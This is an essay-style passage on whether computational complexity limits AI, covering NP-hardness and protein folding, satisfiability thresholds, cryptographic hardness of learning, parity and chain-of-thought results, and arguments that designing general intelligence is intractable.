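Naam listed protein folding among the problems that had remained hard despite decades of faster computers. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. AlphaFold's problem was different from the NP-hard one that people sometimes say it solved.

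The NP-hard problem is to find the lowest-energy shape for an arbitrary chain. In a simplified version, the chain lies on a cubic grid, each link either repels water or doesn't, and the solver must bring as many water-repelling links together as possible. A chain of 100 links has more than 10^67 possible shapes. In 1998, theorists proved that even this version is NP-hard.

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins found in living things. Evolution tends to keep chains that fold quickly and reliably, so the chains that are hardest in theory may rarely occur in nature. AlphaFold also uses information that the theorem doesn't assume. It learned from more than 100,000 measured structures and compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two links touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so links that change together are probably close. The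 network combines many such clues into a three-dimensional shape. It doesn't prove that this shape has the lowest energy, and its accuracy falls when a protein has few known relatives.

AlphaFold's success therefore doesn't contradict the hardness theorem. NP-hardness alone was not a good reason to expect AlphaFold to fail, because that prediction also requires assuming that natural proteins resemble the worst case.

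### The threshold in random satisfiability

The sharp change that Moore compares to water freezing occurs at a known point in random 3-SAT. In this version of satisfiability, each clause contains three variables chosen at random, each equally likely to be negated or not. When there are many variables, almost all formulas have a solution if there are fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost none do if there are more. The change becomes more sudden as the number of variables grows.

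A short calculation shows why there must be such a change. Each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and r clauses per variable has 2^n × (7/8)^(rn) solutions on average. This average shrinks towards zero once r exceeds 5.19, so beyond that point almost no formula has a solution. The real threshold is lower because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions inflate the average. Physicists calculated 4.27 with methods that aren't fully rigorous, and experiments agree with it. Theorists have proved only that the change happens between about 3.52 and 4.49.

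In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that a standard search program took longest near the threshold, where about half the formulas have solutions. The program soon finds a solution when there are few clauses, and when there are many it soon reaches contradictions that let it abandon large parts of the search. Near the threshold, it often makes a long series of guesses before it reaches a contradiction. Programs that must determine for certain whether a solution exists can handle only a few hundred variables there, compared with the millions in Rintanen's planning problems.

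The satisfiability threshold is a loose analogy for a threshold in intelligence. The figure of 4.27 clauses per variable applies only to random formulas. One of Rintanen's airport-planning problems has about 97 clauses per variable, yet it has a solution and his planner found it. General intelligence has no obvious counterpart to this ratio and no agreed distribution of problems. The satisfiability threshold is also a property of the formulas, so a more powerful solver does not move it, whereas people who expect general intelligence to appear above some amount of computation are talking about the solver. They also expect crossing the threshold to produce a new ability, but in satisfiability it makes solutions disappear.

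### Problems that stay hard

Gwern's examples show that worst-case hardness often doesn't matter in practice, but some problems seem to be hard on typical inputs too. Suppose that in a town of a million people, each pair are friends with probability one half. The largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will have fewer than 40 members. Now suppose someone secretly chooses 100 people and makes them all friends with each other. This group is almost certainly the only one of its size, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that reliably finds such groups in large towns. The known methods need a group comparable in size to the square root of the population, which here is 1,000.

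Approximation is not always easier, either. A random assignment satisfies seven-eighths (87.5%) of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above seven-eighths, even for formulas in which every clause can be satisfied at once. Guaranteeing even 88% is therefore intractable unless P equals NP.

The success with traveling salesmen also depends on costs behaving like distances, so that a direct trip never costs more than a detour. Suppose instead that travel between two of n cities costs 1 if a direct road connects them and 1,000n if not. A tour that uses only roads costs n, and any other tour costs more than 1,000n. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the cheapest tour would reveal whether a tour using only roads exists, which is an NP-complete problem. With arbitrary costs, even a very poor approximation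 is intractable in the worst case. Kwisthout and colleagues make a similar point about cognition with their results on approximate explanations.

These replies mean that the optimist can't dismiss a hardness result just by mentioning heuristics. But the pessimist has to show that the tasks people want machines to do are more like finding the hidden group of friends than like scheduling satellites. Nobody has shown this for most everyday tasks, and people's success at them is some evidence against it.

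### Whether intelligence has a complexity class

A more deflationary argument is that these results concern whole classes of problems. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that a person or machine faces particular instances, and may be able to exploit some regularity in them or avoid the problem altogether. Claims such as "ideal utility maximisation is intractable" therefore don't establish a limit on anyone's abilities without a further argument.

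That is correct, but it can't show that particular instances are easy. A single encrypted message has no complexity class either, yet it may be impossible to read without the key. A commenter on the post accepts that some ciphers would probably defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would limit it in practice.

General intelligence has no agreed formal definition, so nobody can prove that it is NP-hard or cite complexity theory as proof that it is easy. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. He thinks that deriving a real limit would require connecting the performance of particular algorithms to particular tasks and resources.

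Guerzhoy's taxonomy suggests that many sceptics of language models are arguing about what the models can learn, rather than about the difficulty of performing a task. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that human-level language requires an internal model of the world, which language models lack. Large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so Guerzhoy interprets this as a claim that the networks can't learn a world model from text. He interprets Judea Pearl's argument that language models can't reason about interventions in the same way. But he classes the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" as a claim about what they can represent, because it likens them to programs that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such programs can't add arbitrarily long numbers.

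Guerzhoy counts many arguments as claims about learnability, partly because he treats a critic's claim that a network lacks some mechanism as a claim about learning. This is reasonable, since few of these critics offer a proof that the mechanism couldn't fit in the network. If he is right, settling whether human-level language is in P would not change many sceptics' minds.

### Whether mathematics is inherently difficult for machines

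Mathematics is a better test of the optimists' position because its problems are precisely stated. The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, argue that AI won't radically change how hard it is to settle significant open questions. They treat discovering proofs as roughly as hard as deciding whether any given statement follows from a set of axioms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general.

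Restricting the subject matter doesn't necessarily help. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin studied statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can determine whether any such statement is true, but in the worst case it needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for a statement of length n, where c is a constant. Lengthening the statement by a fixed amount squares this minimum number of steps. In 1974, Rabin took such results as a sign that theorem-proving programs would often fail even on rather short sentences.

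Dean and Naibo anticipate the objection that AI has already succeeded at protein folding and board games. They reply that a general method for deciding provability would also solve every other problem in its complexity class, something the methods behind those successes presumably can't do. But they concede that mathematicians want proofs of particular statements, not a method for all of them.

Dean and Naibo observe that computers had proved only minor results, mostly by brute force. In 2016, for example, a satisfiability program showed that nobody can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue without giving all three members of some Pythagorean triple (such as 3, 4 and 5) the same colour. Brute force can prove that a number with some easily checked property exists, because the search can stop when it finds one. It can't prove a claim about every number, such as Goldbach's conjecture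 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But a program could search for a proof of such a claim, and Dean and Naibo admit that nothing in principle prevents an automated system from resolving a question as famous as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, in which the velocity becomes infinite, in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and solved it in 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, that amounts to about a century of work by a single agent. The system spent another 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language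 that lets a computer verify every step.

Mint cautioned that independent mathematicians still had to examine the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, though "not without controversy". Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must still confirm that the statement matches the original question.

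If the proof holds up, automated systems are no longer confined to minor questions, since Dean and Naibo used the Millennium Prize Problems as their best-known example of significant ones. The proof also doesn't fit their account of brute force well. It claims that there exists a flow that breaks down, but no simple calculation could confirm that a candidate flow does so. The theorems about deciding every statement remain true, but the argument is weak where it assumes that the questions mathematicians care about are as hard for machines as the general problem. We can't tell from one solved question how many of the others are easier than the general problem, and the agents may have found an unusually favourable case.

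## Whether real-world data belong to the hard cases of learning

The Ingenia Theorem shows that every efficient learner fails on some data. Guerzhoy answers that data about human behaviour may not be of that kind. To judge whether they are, we need to know what makes data hard to learn from. Computer scientists have studied this since 1984, when Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of efficient learning.

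### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant considered a learner who must work out a rule from labelled examples. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, compares this to a child looking at a picture book while an adult says which pictures show dogs. Each object is a string of n bits recording its features, and an unknown rule f labels it 1 or 0. The learner knows f belongs to a certain class of rules, but doesn't know the distribution D from which the objects are drawn.

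An algorithm learns the class in Valiant's sense if, for every rule f in the class, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it has at least a 1 − δ chance of producing a hypothesis h with

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε,

where x is a new object from D. The hypothesis is "approximately correct" because it may be wrong about a fraction ε of objects, and only "probably" so because the examples might be unrepresentative. Learning is efficient if the running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ and the hypothesis is quick to use.

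Suppose the rule is a list of features that an object must have or must lack, such as "has fur, barks and has no wings". With 100 features, there are about 5 × 10^47 such lists. The learner can start with all 200 possible conditions and cross out each one that some positive example violates. About 2,300 examples are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, and the learner needs only one pass through them.

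That number comes from a short calculation. A hypothesis that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of objects fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If there are H hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits is at most H(1 − ε)^m, which falls below δ once m reaches (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε. This bound grows only with the logarithm of H, so even enormous classes need fairly few examples. For the class of all programs of up to a million bits, about 14 million examples are enough at the same accuracy and confidence.

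The obstacle is therefore usually computation rather than data. Servedio notes that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn anything that a polynomial-size circuit (a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates) can compute, if the learner has exponential time to find a hypothesis that fits the examples.

### What theorists have proved hard to learn

Every result showing that it is infeasible to find a hypothesis that fits the data depends on an unproved assumption, because if P equalled NP, an efficient program could find one for any reasonable hypothesis class. The results differ in how strong an assumption they need and in what they rule out.

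Blum and Rivest (1992), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights fits a given set of labelled examples. Assuming only that P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every set of examples. The result applies only to a learner that must use this exact network.

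Servedio gives a simpler example of the same restriction. Suppose the rule consists of three lists of conditions, and an object qualifies if it meets every condition on at least one list. Finding three lists that fit the examples is NP-hard, because the examples can encode the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours share a colour. Each country becomes a positive example and each pair of neighbours a negative example, and three lists can fit these examples if and only if such a colouring exists.

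However, the difficulty disappears if the learner can write its hypothesis in a different form. If an object meets every condition on one of the lists, it also meets at least one condition in every trio made by taking one condition from each list. The reverse is also true, so the rule is equivalent to a long list of such trios. With 100 features there are at most 200^3, or 8 million, trios, and the learner can cross out the wrong ones as before. The longer hypothesis is easier to find, and engineers may benefit from something similar when they train networks with far more units than a task needs. Hirahara's theorem, on which van Rooij and colleagues rely, also depends on a limit on the length of the hypothesis.

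Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that some learning problems are hard whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. They used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret can decrypt it. Suppose the owner publishes the number 55. To encrypt 7, a sender cubes it to get 343 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 13. To decrypt 13, the owner raises it to the power 27 and again keeps the remainder, which is 7. Calculating the exponent 27 requires the factors of 55, which are easy to find, but factoring is infeasible for numbers with hundreds of digits.

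An eavesdropper can encrypt as many numbers as she likes to get labelled examples of decryption, such as "13 becomes 7". Learning the decryption rule from these examples, in any form, would break the cipher. Kearns and Valiant also simplified the rule by including the powers y, y^2, y^4, y^8 and so on of the encrypted number y in the input, so that decryption only requires multiplying some of them together. (For example, y^27 is y × y^2 × y^8 × y^16.) A polynomial-size Boolean formula can do this, so Boolean formulas are hard to learn if codes like this are secure. So are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed memory that read one symbol at a time.

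Networks can be hard to learn even when the inputs are less peculiar than those in that proof. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. Their inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and a network with two hidden layers computes the labels without error. Learning to predict these labels is infeasible if learning with rounding, a problem from lattice-based cryptography, is hard, because the network's weights can hide a cipher.

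These cryptographic assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP because they concern typical instances rather than the worst ones, and such assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) derived several hardness results from a new assumption about random constraint problems. According to Servedio, other theorists soon refuted that assumption, though later work proved similar results from weaker assumptions that have survived more scrutiny.

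The difficulty of learning a rule can also depend heavily on how the examples are distributed. Suppose a rule has many lists of conditions, and an object qualifies by meeting every condition on any one list. The best known method that works for every distribution takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner needs only about n^(log n) steps. It can ignore long lists, because a random object meets all the conditions on a list of 30 only about once in a billion times. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia Theorem relies on this kind of difference.

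### One-way functions and five possible worlds

Many of these results depend on whether one-way functions exist. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since nobody knows how to recover the primes efficiently from the product. Given any one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function. Someone with the secret key can compute it quickly, but its outputs look random to anyone else.

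Valiant noticed in 1984 that nobody can efficiently learn a pseudorandom function. If somebody had an efficient learner, we could run it on a function that is either pseudorandom or a real table of coin tosses, and test its hypothesis on inputs it hadn't seen. On the coin tosses, no hypothesis can be right more than half the time on average. If the learner did noticeably better on the pseudorandom function, we could tell the two apart, which is supposed to be infeasible. This argument works even if the learner can choose which inputs to see labelled. So if one-way functions exist, there are short, fast programs that produce data no efficient learner can learn to predict.

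If they don't exist, prediction becomes possible on average. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, set out a result that Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton proved in 1993. It has three conditions:

1. No one-way function exists, not even one that is hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths.
2. An efficient program draws the rule f at random from a distribution P over polynomial-size circuits.
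3. An efficient program draws the inputs independently from a distribution D.

For any such P and D, some efficient learner predicts the label of a new input with probability at least 1/2 + 1/q(n), where q is a polynomial. This probability is over the random choice of f, the examples and the new input, so the learner may fail completely on rules that P rarely produces. Blum and his co-authors also used a different argument to obtain accurate prediction rather than this slight advantage over guessing.

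In that argument, the whole process that generates the data is treated as a function from random bits to a list of labelled examples. If this function isn't one-way, a program can run it backwards to find random bits that would have produced the observed examples. These bits determine a rule that fits the examples. With enough examples, such a rule will usually also be right about new inputs.

*No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) had already sketched a general method of this kind, called universal extrapolation. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) turned it into a framework for building strong learning algorithms whenever one-way functions don't exist, including algorithms that work without being given the distributions in advance.

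Pessiland is one of five worlds that Impagliazzo (1995) describes in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. Each is consistent with what theorists have proved so far, and nobody knows which one we live in.

| World | NP problems | One-way functions | What efficient learners can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy | None | Find a small circuit that fits the data whenever one exists |
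| Heuristica | Hard in the worst case, easy on typical instances | None | Learn any rule that a small circuit computes, if an efficient program draws the inputs |
| Pessiland | Hard on typical instances | None | Predict well on average, if efficient programs draw both the rule and the inputs |
| Minicrypt | Hard on typical instances | Exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Learn some classes of rules, but not small circuits in general |
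| Cryptomania | Hard on typical instances | Exist, and so does public-key encryption | The same, with simple formulas among the classes that are hard |

*Average-Case Complexity* explains that Heuristica has no one-way functions because a method that solves typical NP problems can also invert typical outputs. Impagliazzo gave Pessiland its name because it has neither efficient algorithms for typical NP problems nor secure codes. Hirahara and Nanashima nevertheless call it a "wonderland for machine learning".

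Other results connect learning and cryptography just as closely. Oliveira and Santhanam's *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves that, if a different program is allowed for each input length, non-trivial learning is possible exactly when no exponentially secure pseudorandom function exists. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* constructs a polynomial-time counterpart of Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor. The construction assumes that an efficient program can estimate the length of the shortest fast program that outputs a given string, an assumption that is false if secure cryptography exists.

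Most cryptographers think we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. If so, nobody will build a machine that efficiently learns everything a small circuit can compute. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the success of machine learning doesn't conflict with this, because its methods aren't guaranteed to learn arbitrary circuits and aren't known to break standard codes.

This leaves open whether human behaviour resembles the output of a cipher, and it would be hard to prove that it does. Suppose efficient programs could generate human-like data, and somebody proved, without unproven assumptions, that no efficient learner could predict these data on average. By the result of Blum and his co-authors, one-way functions would then exist, at least in the weak sense of the first condition, and so P would differ from NP. Proving that human behaviour is hard to learn on average would thus solve a major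 open problem, unless the proof relied on a cryptographic assumption or showed that human behaviour is too complex for an efficient program to generate.

Knowing how the data arise would not necessarily help a learner either. Goldberg and colleagues discuss learners that receive the full code of the program generating the examples. Suppose that program picks a random message, encrypts it, and outputs the encrypted message along with the first bit of the original. The learner could run the program to get as many examples as it likes, but it might still have to break the encryption to predict the bit from the encrypted message. Similarly, a good simulation of a society wouldn't automatically reveal what its members were thinking when they acted.

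### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a more general argument against machine learning. In the best-known version, published in 1996, David Wolpert proved that every learner is equally accurate on inputs it hasn't seen when accuracy is averaged over all possible rules.

For example, suppose a learner has seen the labels, each 0 or 1, of five of the eight three-bit strings. There are eight ways to label the other three. If these are all equally likely, each unseen label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, regardless of the labels already seen. Any method will then get 1.5 of the three right on average, whether it looks for patterns or guesses at random.

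The theorem assumes that all rules are equally likely. For inputs of 100 bits there are 2^(2^100) rules, and programs of up to a trillion bits can express only about 2^(10^12) of them, a vanishingly small share. A rule drawn at random would almost certainly have no description much shorter than a table of its outputs for all 2^100 inputs, which is about 10^30 entries. In a world of such rules, neither machines nor people could learn anything from experience.

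Guerzhoy points out that whether learning from experience works depends on what the universe is like. Anyone who claims that it can't work in ours needs evidence about our universe, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't provide.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data sets have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, and that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. They found that convolutional networks designed for images could compress the labels of data tables unrelated to images. They also found that language models, even untrained ones with random weights, gave higher probability to simpler sequences.

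Compressing labels matters because a short program that reproduces many of them is likely to predict new ones well. By the calculation that gave the number of examples, if a program of 100,000 bits correctly reproduces a million labels, then with 99% confidence it will be wrong about at most 7% of new objects from the same source. For unstructured data, there is a negligible chance that any program this short would fit the labels.

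The argument from simplicity is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't show that real data are easy to learn from. The outputs of a good cipher also have low Kolmogorov complexity. A program of a few thousand bytes, including the key, can produce billions of outputs that no feasible learner can predict. So learnable data must have a regularity that an efficient learner can find, as well as a short description. The success of neural networks on images, speech and text is direct evidence that these data have such regularities, and it seems more persuasive than the general argument from simplicity.

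### A rule that is simple but hard to find

Parity shows how a short description can be hard to find. Each example consists of 100 random bits and a label. The label is 1 if an odd number of ten particular positions contain a 1, and the learner has to find out which ten positions these are.

There are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of ten positions. Each example eliminates roughly half of the wrong ones, so about 60 examples almost certainly leave only the right set. Finding that set is difficult because a learner with nine positions right and one wrong predicts the label correctly exactly half the time on average, the same as a learner with all ten wrong. The learner can't tell whether a guess is getting closer, so it can't improve the guess step by step.

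Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved that for parities this direction is almost the same whichever set of positions is correct. With 1.7 × 10^13 candidate sets, the typical difference is at most about one part in four million of the gradient's size. A learner would need something like 10^13 examples to detect such a small difference despite the random variation between examples, so it would do no better than trying every set.

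Gradient descent can learn parities when only a few input positions matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary networks on such parities. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. The number of steps before the fall grew rapidly with the number of relevant positions.

Gaussian elimination easily solves noiseless parity, as it does Hirahara's parity rules. In a three-bit example, a, b and c are each 1 if the corresponding position matters and 0 if it doesn't. If the input 110 has label 1, then a + b is odd. If 011 has label 1, then b + c is odd, and if 111 has label 0, then a + b + c is even. Since a + b is odd and a + b + c is even, c must be 1. Then b is 0 and a is 1, so the first and third positions matter. With 100 bits, about 110 examples are almost always enough, and solving the equations takes roughly a million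 steps. The difficulty of noiseless parity therefore depends on the learner, and a proof that gradient methods fail doesn't show that the data are intractable.

Gaussian elimination stops working when some labels are wrong, as they are in most real data. With 1,000 bits and one label in ten wrong, the chance that 1,000 examples are all labeled correctly is about 10^−46. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this noisy version, and some cryptographic systems rely on this problem being hard.

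A related problem is to learn any rule that depends on only k of the n bits. According to Servedio, the main obstacle is finding the relevant bits, and the fastest method he reports for learning from random examples takes about n^(0.6k) steps.

The problem is far easier for a learner that can do experiments. To learn a parity on 100 bits, it can ask for the label of one input, then flip each bit in turn and ask again. The label changes if and only if the parity includes the flipped bit, so 101 questions are enough to identify the parity. A gradient learner would learn nothing useful from 101 random examples.

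### Learning from intermediate steps

A learner can also succeed if the examples include the intermediate steps. Suppose each example gives the parity of the first two relevant bits, then the parity of that result and the third relevant bit, and so on, until the ninth step gives the label. At each step, the learner only has to find which two earlier values combine to give the next. There are 4,950 possible pairs at the first step, when it chooses from the 100 bits. By the last step, the eight intermediate results have increased the choice to 108 values, which gives 5,778 pairs.

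The nine steps together involve about 48,000 candidates instead of 1.7 × 10^13. A wrong pair matches a given example half the time, so around 30 examples are enough to identify the right pair at each step. The steps also help gradient descent, because a parity of two values produces a much larger gradient signal than a parity of ten.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that neural networks can learn parities from worked steps, even though they can't feasibly learn them from the answers alone. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners*, generalised this to any function that an efficient program computes. He showed that even very simple next-token predictors can learn such a function if the training text includes suitable intermediate steps. Like language models, these predictors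 learn to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Malach proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how many intermediate steps the text must show.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares learners that see every step of a chain of thought with learners that see only the question and final answer, assuming that the same rule produces each step from the previous ones. When the steps are visible, the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the chain. For one simple class of rules based on weighted sums and thresholds, learning from visible steps is efficient, but learning from final answers alone is infeasible under standard hardness assumptions.

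In all these results, somebody has to provide the steps. A learner that produces its own steps and finds out only whether its final answer was right has to do the original search again, at least if it starts without knowing which bits matter. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied an intermediate case in which most training sequences give the parity directly and only a few show the steps. Training on this mixture with next-token prediction alone was extremely inefficient. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, let the models use the rare worked examples. Training text written by people may resemble this mixture, since people explain their reasoning only some of the time.

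Training examples can also be useful because they differ from the situations the learner will later face. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that if one-way functions exist, some classes of rules can be learned for a given test distribution only by training on a different one. A hypothetical cipher might reveal its key when given a few special inputs. Ordinary use would almost never include them, but a teacher could put them in the lesson. So when we judge whether human abilities are learnable, we should consider more than a random sample of human behaviour, because the data also include textbooks, exercises and corrections written to help others learn.

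Intermediate steps can reveal a cipher's key. Many ciphers mix the key into the data by a kind of addition, so an observer who saw the values before and after that step could recover the key by subtraction. The hardness proofs therefore depend on keeping these values hidden. People also leave out much of their working, usually unintentionally. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and people can't explain how they recognise a face. For abilities like these, a learner has to learn from inputs and outputs alone, as image classifiers already do.

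### Where human behaviour belongs

Nobody has characterised the distribution of human behaviour well enough to say whether it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy suggests that until somebody does, researchers could perhaps check a proposed reduction empirically but couldn't prove it mathematically.

Knowing which class of functions human behaviour belongs to wouldn't settle whether that behaviour is hard to learn. Neurons behave somewhat like threshold units, so whatever a brain computes in a second or two may belong to the class of shallow threshold networks. Kearns and Valiant gave good reason to think that no efficient method learns every function in that class, but some of its functions are easy to learn, such as Guerzhoy's rule for sorting dark images from bright ones.

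The known hard examples of learning problems are not a representative sample. Theorists built most of them by deliberately concealing a key or hiding a pattern among random data, so that the result would be unpredictable. People mostly behave in ways that others can understand, and they have to pass on their language and skills to children who see only a limited number of examples. Ordinary speech and everyday reasoning are therefore unlikely to work like a cipher. This argument is weaker for rare abilities, such as making an original scientific discovery, because there are few examples of them and even fewer records of the steps.

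Children learn from real-world data, but this does not guarantee that a machine can, because children start with inductive biases that evolution produced. Nobody has yet written those biases down or worked out how much computation it would take to find them.

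## What the brain and its evolution show about the cost of finding intelligence

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a millionth of the power of a large supercomputer, yet people use it to hold conversations, plan journeys and learn trades. If brains are physical systems, then at least one kind of physical system can perform general intelligence on little power. This existence argument assumes less than the tractable cognition thesis, because it concerns only problems of the size people face and doesn't depend on how the computation required grows for larger ones. But it doesn't show how hard it is to find a system that works as well as the brain. Evolution produced the brain after billions of years of search, and its success may have depended on luck.

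Some writers think that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers will probably succeed too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways to defend this inference. The first is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. They doubt this, because simulating all the nervous systems involved would take more computing power than another century of hardware progress would supply. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since natural selection also had to produce metabolism and defences against parasites, but nobody knows how much computing this would save. The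 second is that a problem solved by a blind process can't be extremely hard, so intelligent engineers should be able to solve it by some method of their own. Both defences assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

### Kosoy's argument that design is intractable

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, challenged that assumption in *Computation complexity of AGI design*, which she posted in 2015 under the name Squark. She begins with three resemblances between general intelligence and NP-complete problems:

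1. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP. Mathematics seems to forbid such "magic wands", and a generally intelligent program would be one, since people could delegate every other problem to it.
2. Solomonoff induction becomes computable if it considers only programs that run for at most T steps, but it then takes on the order of T × 2^T steps. Under certain assumptions, a machine that solved NP-complete problems instantly would make it tractable.
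3. A general reasoner probably has to judge how likely mathematical statements are before it can prove them, and this ability also seems connected to P and NP.

Kosoy accepts that humans are intelligent without any such machine in their heads, so she thinks the difficulty lies in design. Suppose a formula scores every program by its intelligence. Designing a mind then means searching for a program with a high score, and she conjectures that the time this takes grows exponentially with the program's length. In particular, she expects intelligent programs to have high Levin complexity. The Levin complexity of a program x is the smallest value of

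|p| + log T(p),

where p is any program that outputs x, |p| is its length in bits, and T(p) is the number of steps it takes. If this value is k (with logarithms to base 2), a systematic search that gives shorter programs more time will produce x after roughly 2^k steps. When k is 60, a supercomputer performing 10^18 steps a second needs about a second. When k is 150, it needs more than 10^19 years.

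Evolution had limited resources too, so if Kosoy's conjecture is right, it should have failed to produce general intelligence. She argues that it nearly always does fail, but that in an infinite universe even an extremely unlikely success happens on some planets, and observers exist only on those planets. She divides human intelligence into an "easy" module, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a "hard" one, which appeared by luck, perhaps in a chimp-like ancestor. Engineers can't count on the same luck, so they would have to take the hard module from the brain and could redesign only the easy one.

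The analogy with NP-complete problems is weak because, as Gwern points out, intelligent agents rarely need to solve every instance. A commenter noted that an NP-complete problem may be easy except at extremely large sizes, and Kosoy agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if the general design problem is exponential.

The difficulty of designing intelligence also depends on what the designers already have. The trained weights of a language model may fill a trillion bytes, but a much shorter program produces them from a large body of text, so engineers only have to find that program. Since 2015, they have built far more general systems this way without copying a brain. Kosoy placed the hard step beyond the AI of that time, so this progress doesn't refute her, but it leaves fewer places where that step could be.

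Kosoy's scenario also requires that there be no easier route to intelligence than extreme luck. Suppose the hard module needed 1,000 particular bits of genetic information to appear together, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^301. If intelligence can also evolve gradually with a better chance than that, far more civilisations will have arisen gradually, and ours is probably one of them.

Another reply is that children reliably grow into intelligent adults, even though evolution may have needed to succeed only once. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, and some of it builds livers and bones. That is far too little to list the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections, so most of the wiring must come from rules of growth and from learning. An engineer would therefore need to find only those rules, not the design of a finished adult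 mind.

This limits how long the design has to be, but a short design can still be hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key is far shorter than a genome, yet no feasible search would find it. The reply also fits Kosoy's practical advice, because someone who works out the rules by studying embryos and children is still copying the brain.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Kosoy later added a note calling her treatment of observers and luck "unforgivably oversimplified" and acknowledging that Shulman and Bostrom's paper is relevant. They compare two possibilities. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the second, only one planet with life in 10^1000 does. In either case, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Whether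 our existence is evidence for the first possibility depends on a disputed rule of probability, which they illustrate with a coin toss.

Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and you discover that your room is among the first ten. How likely is heads?

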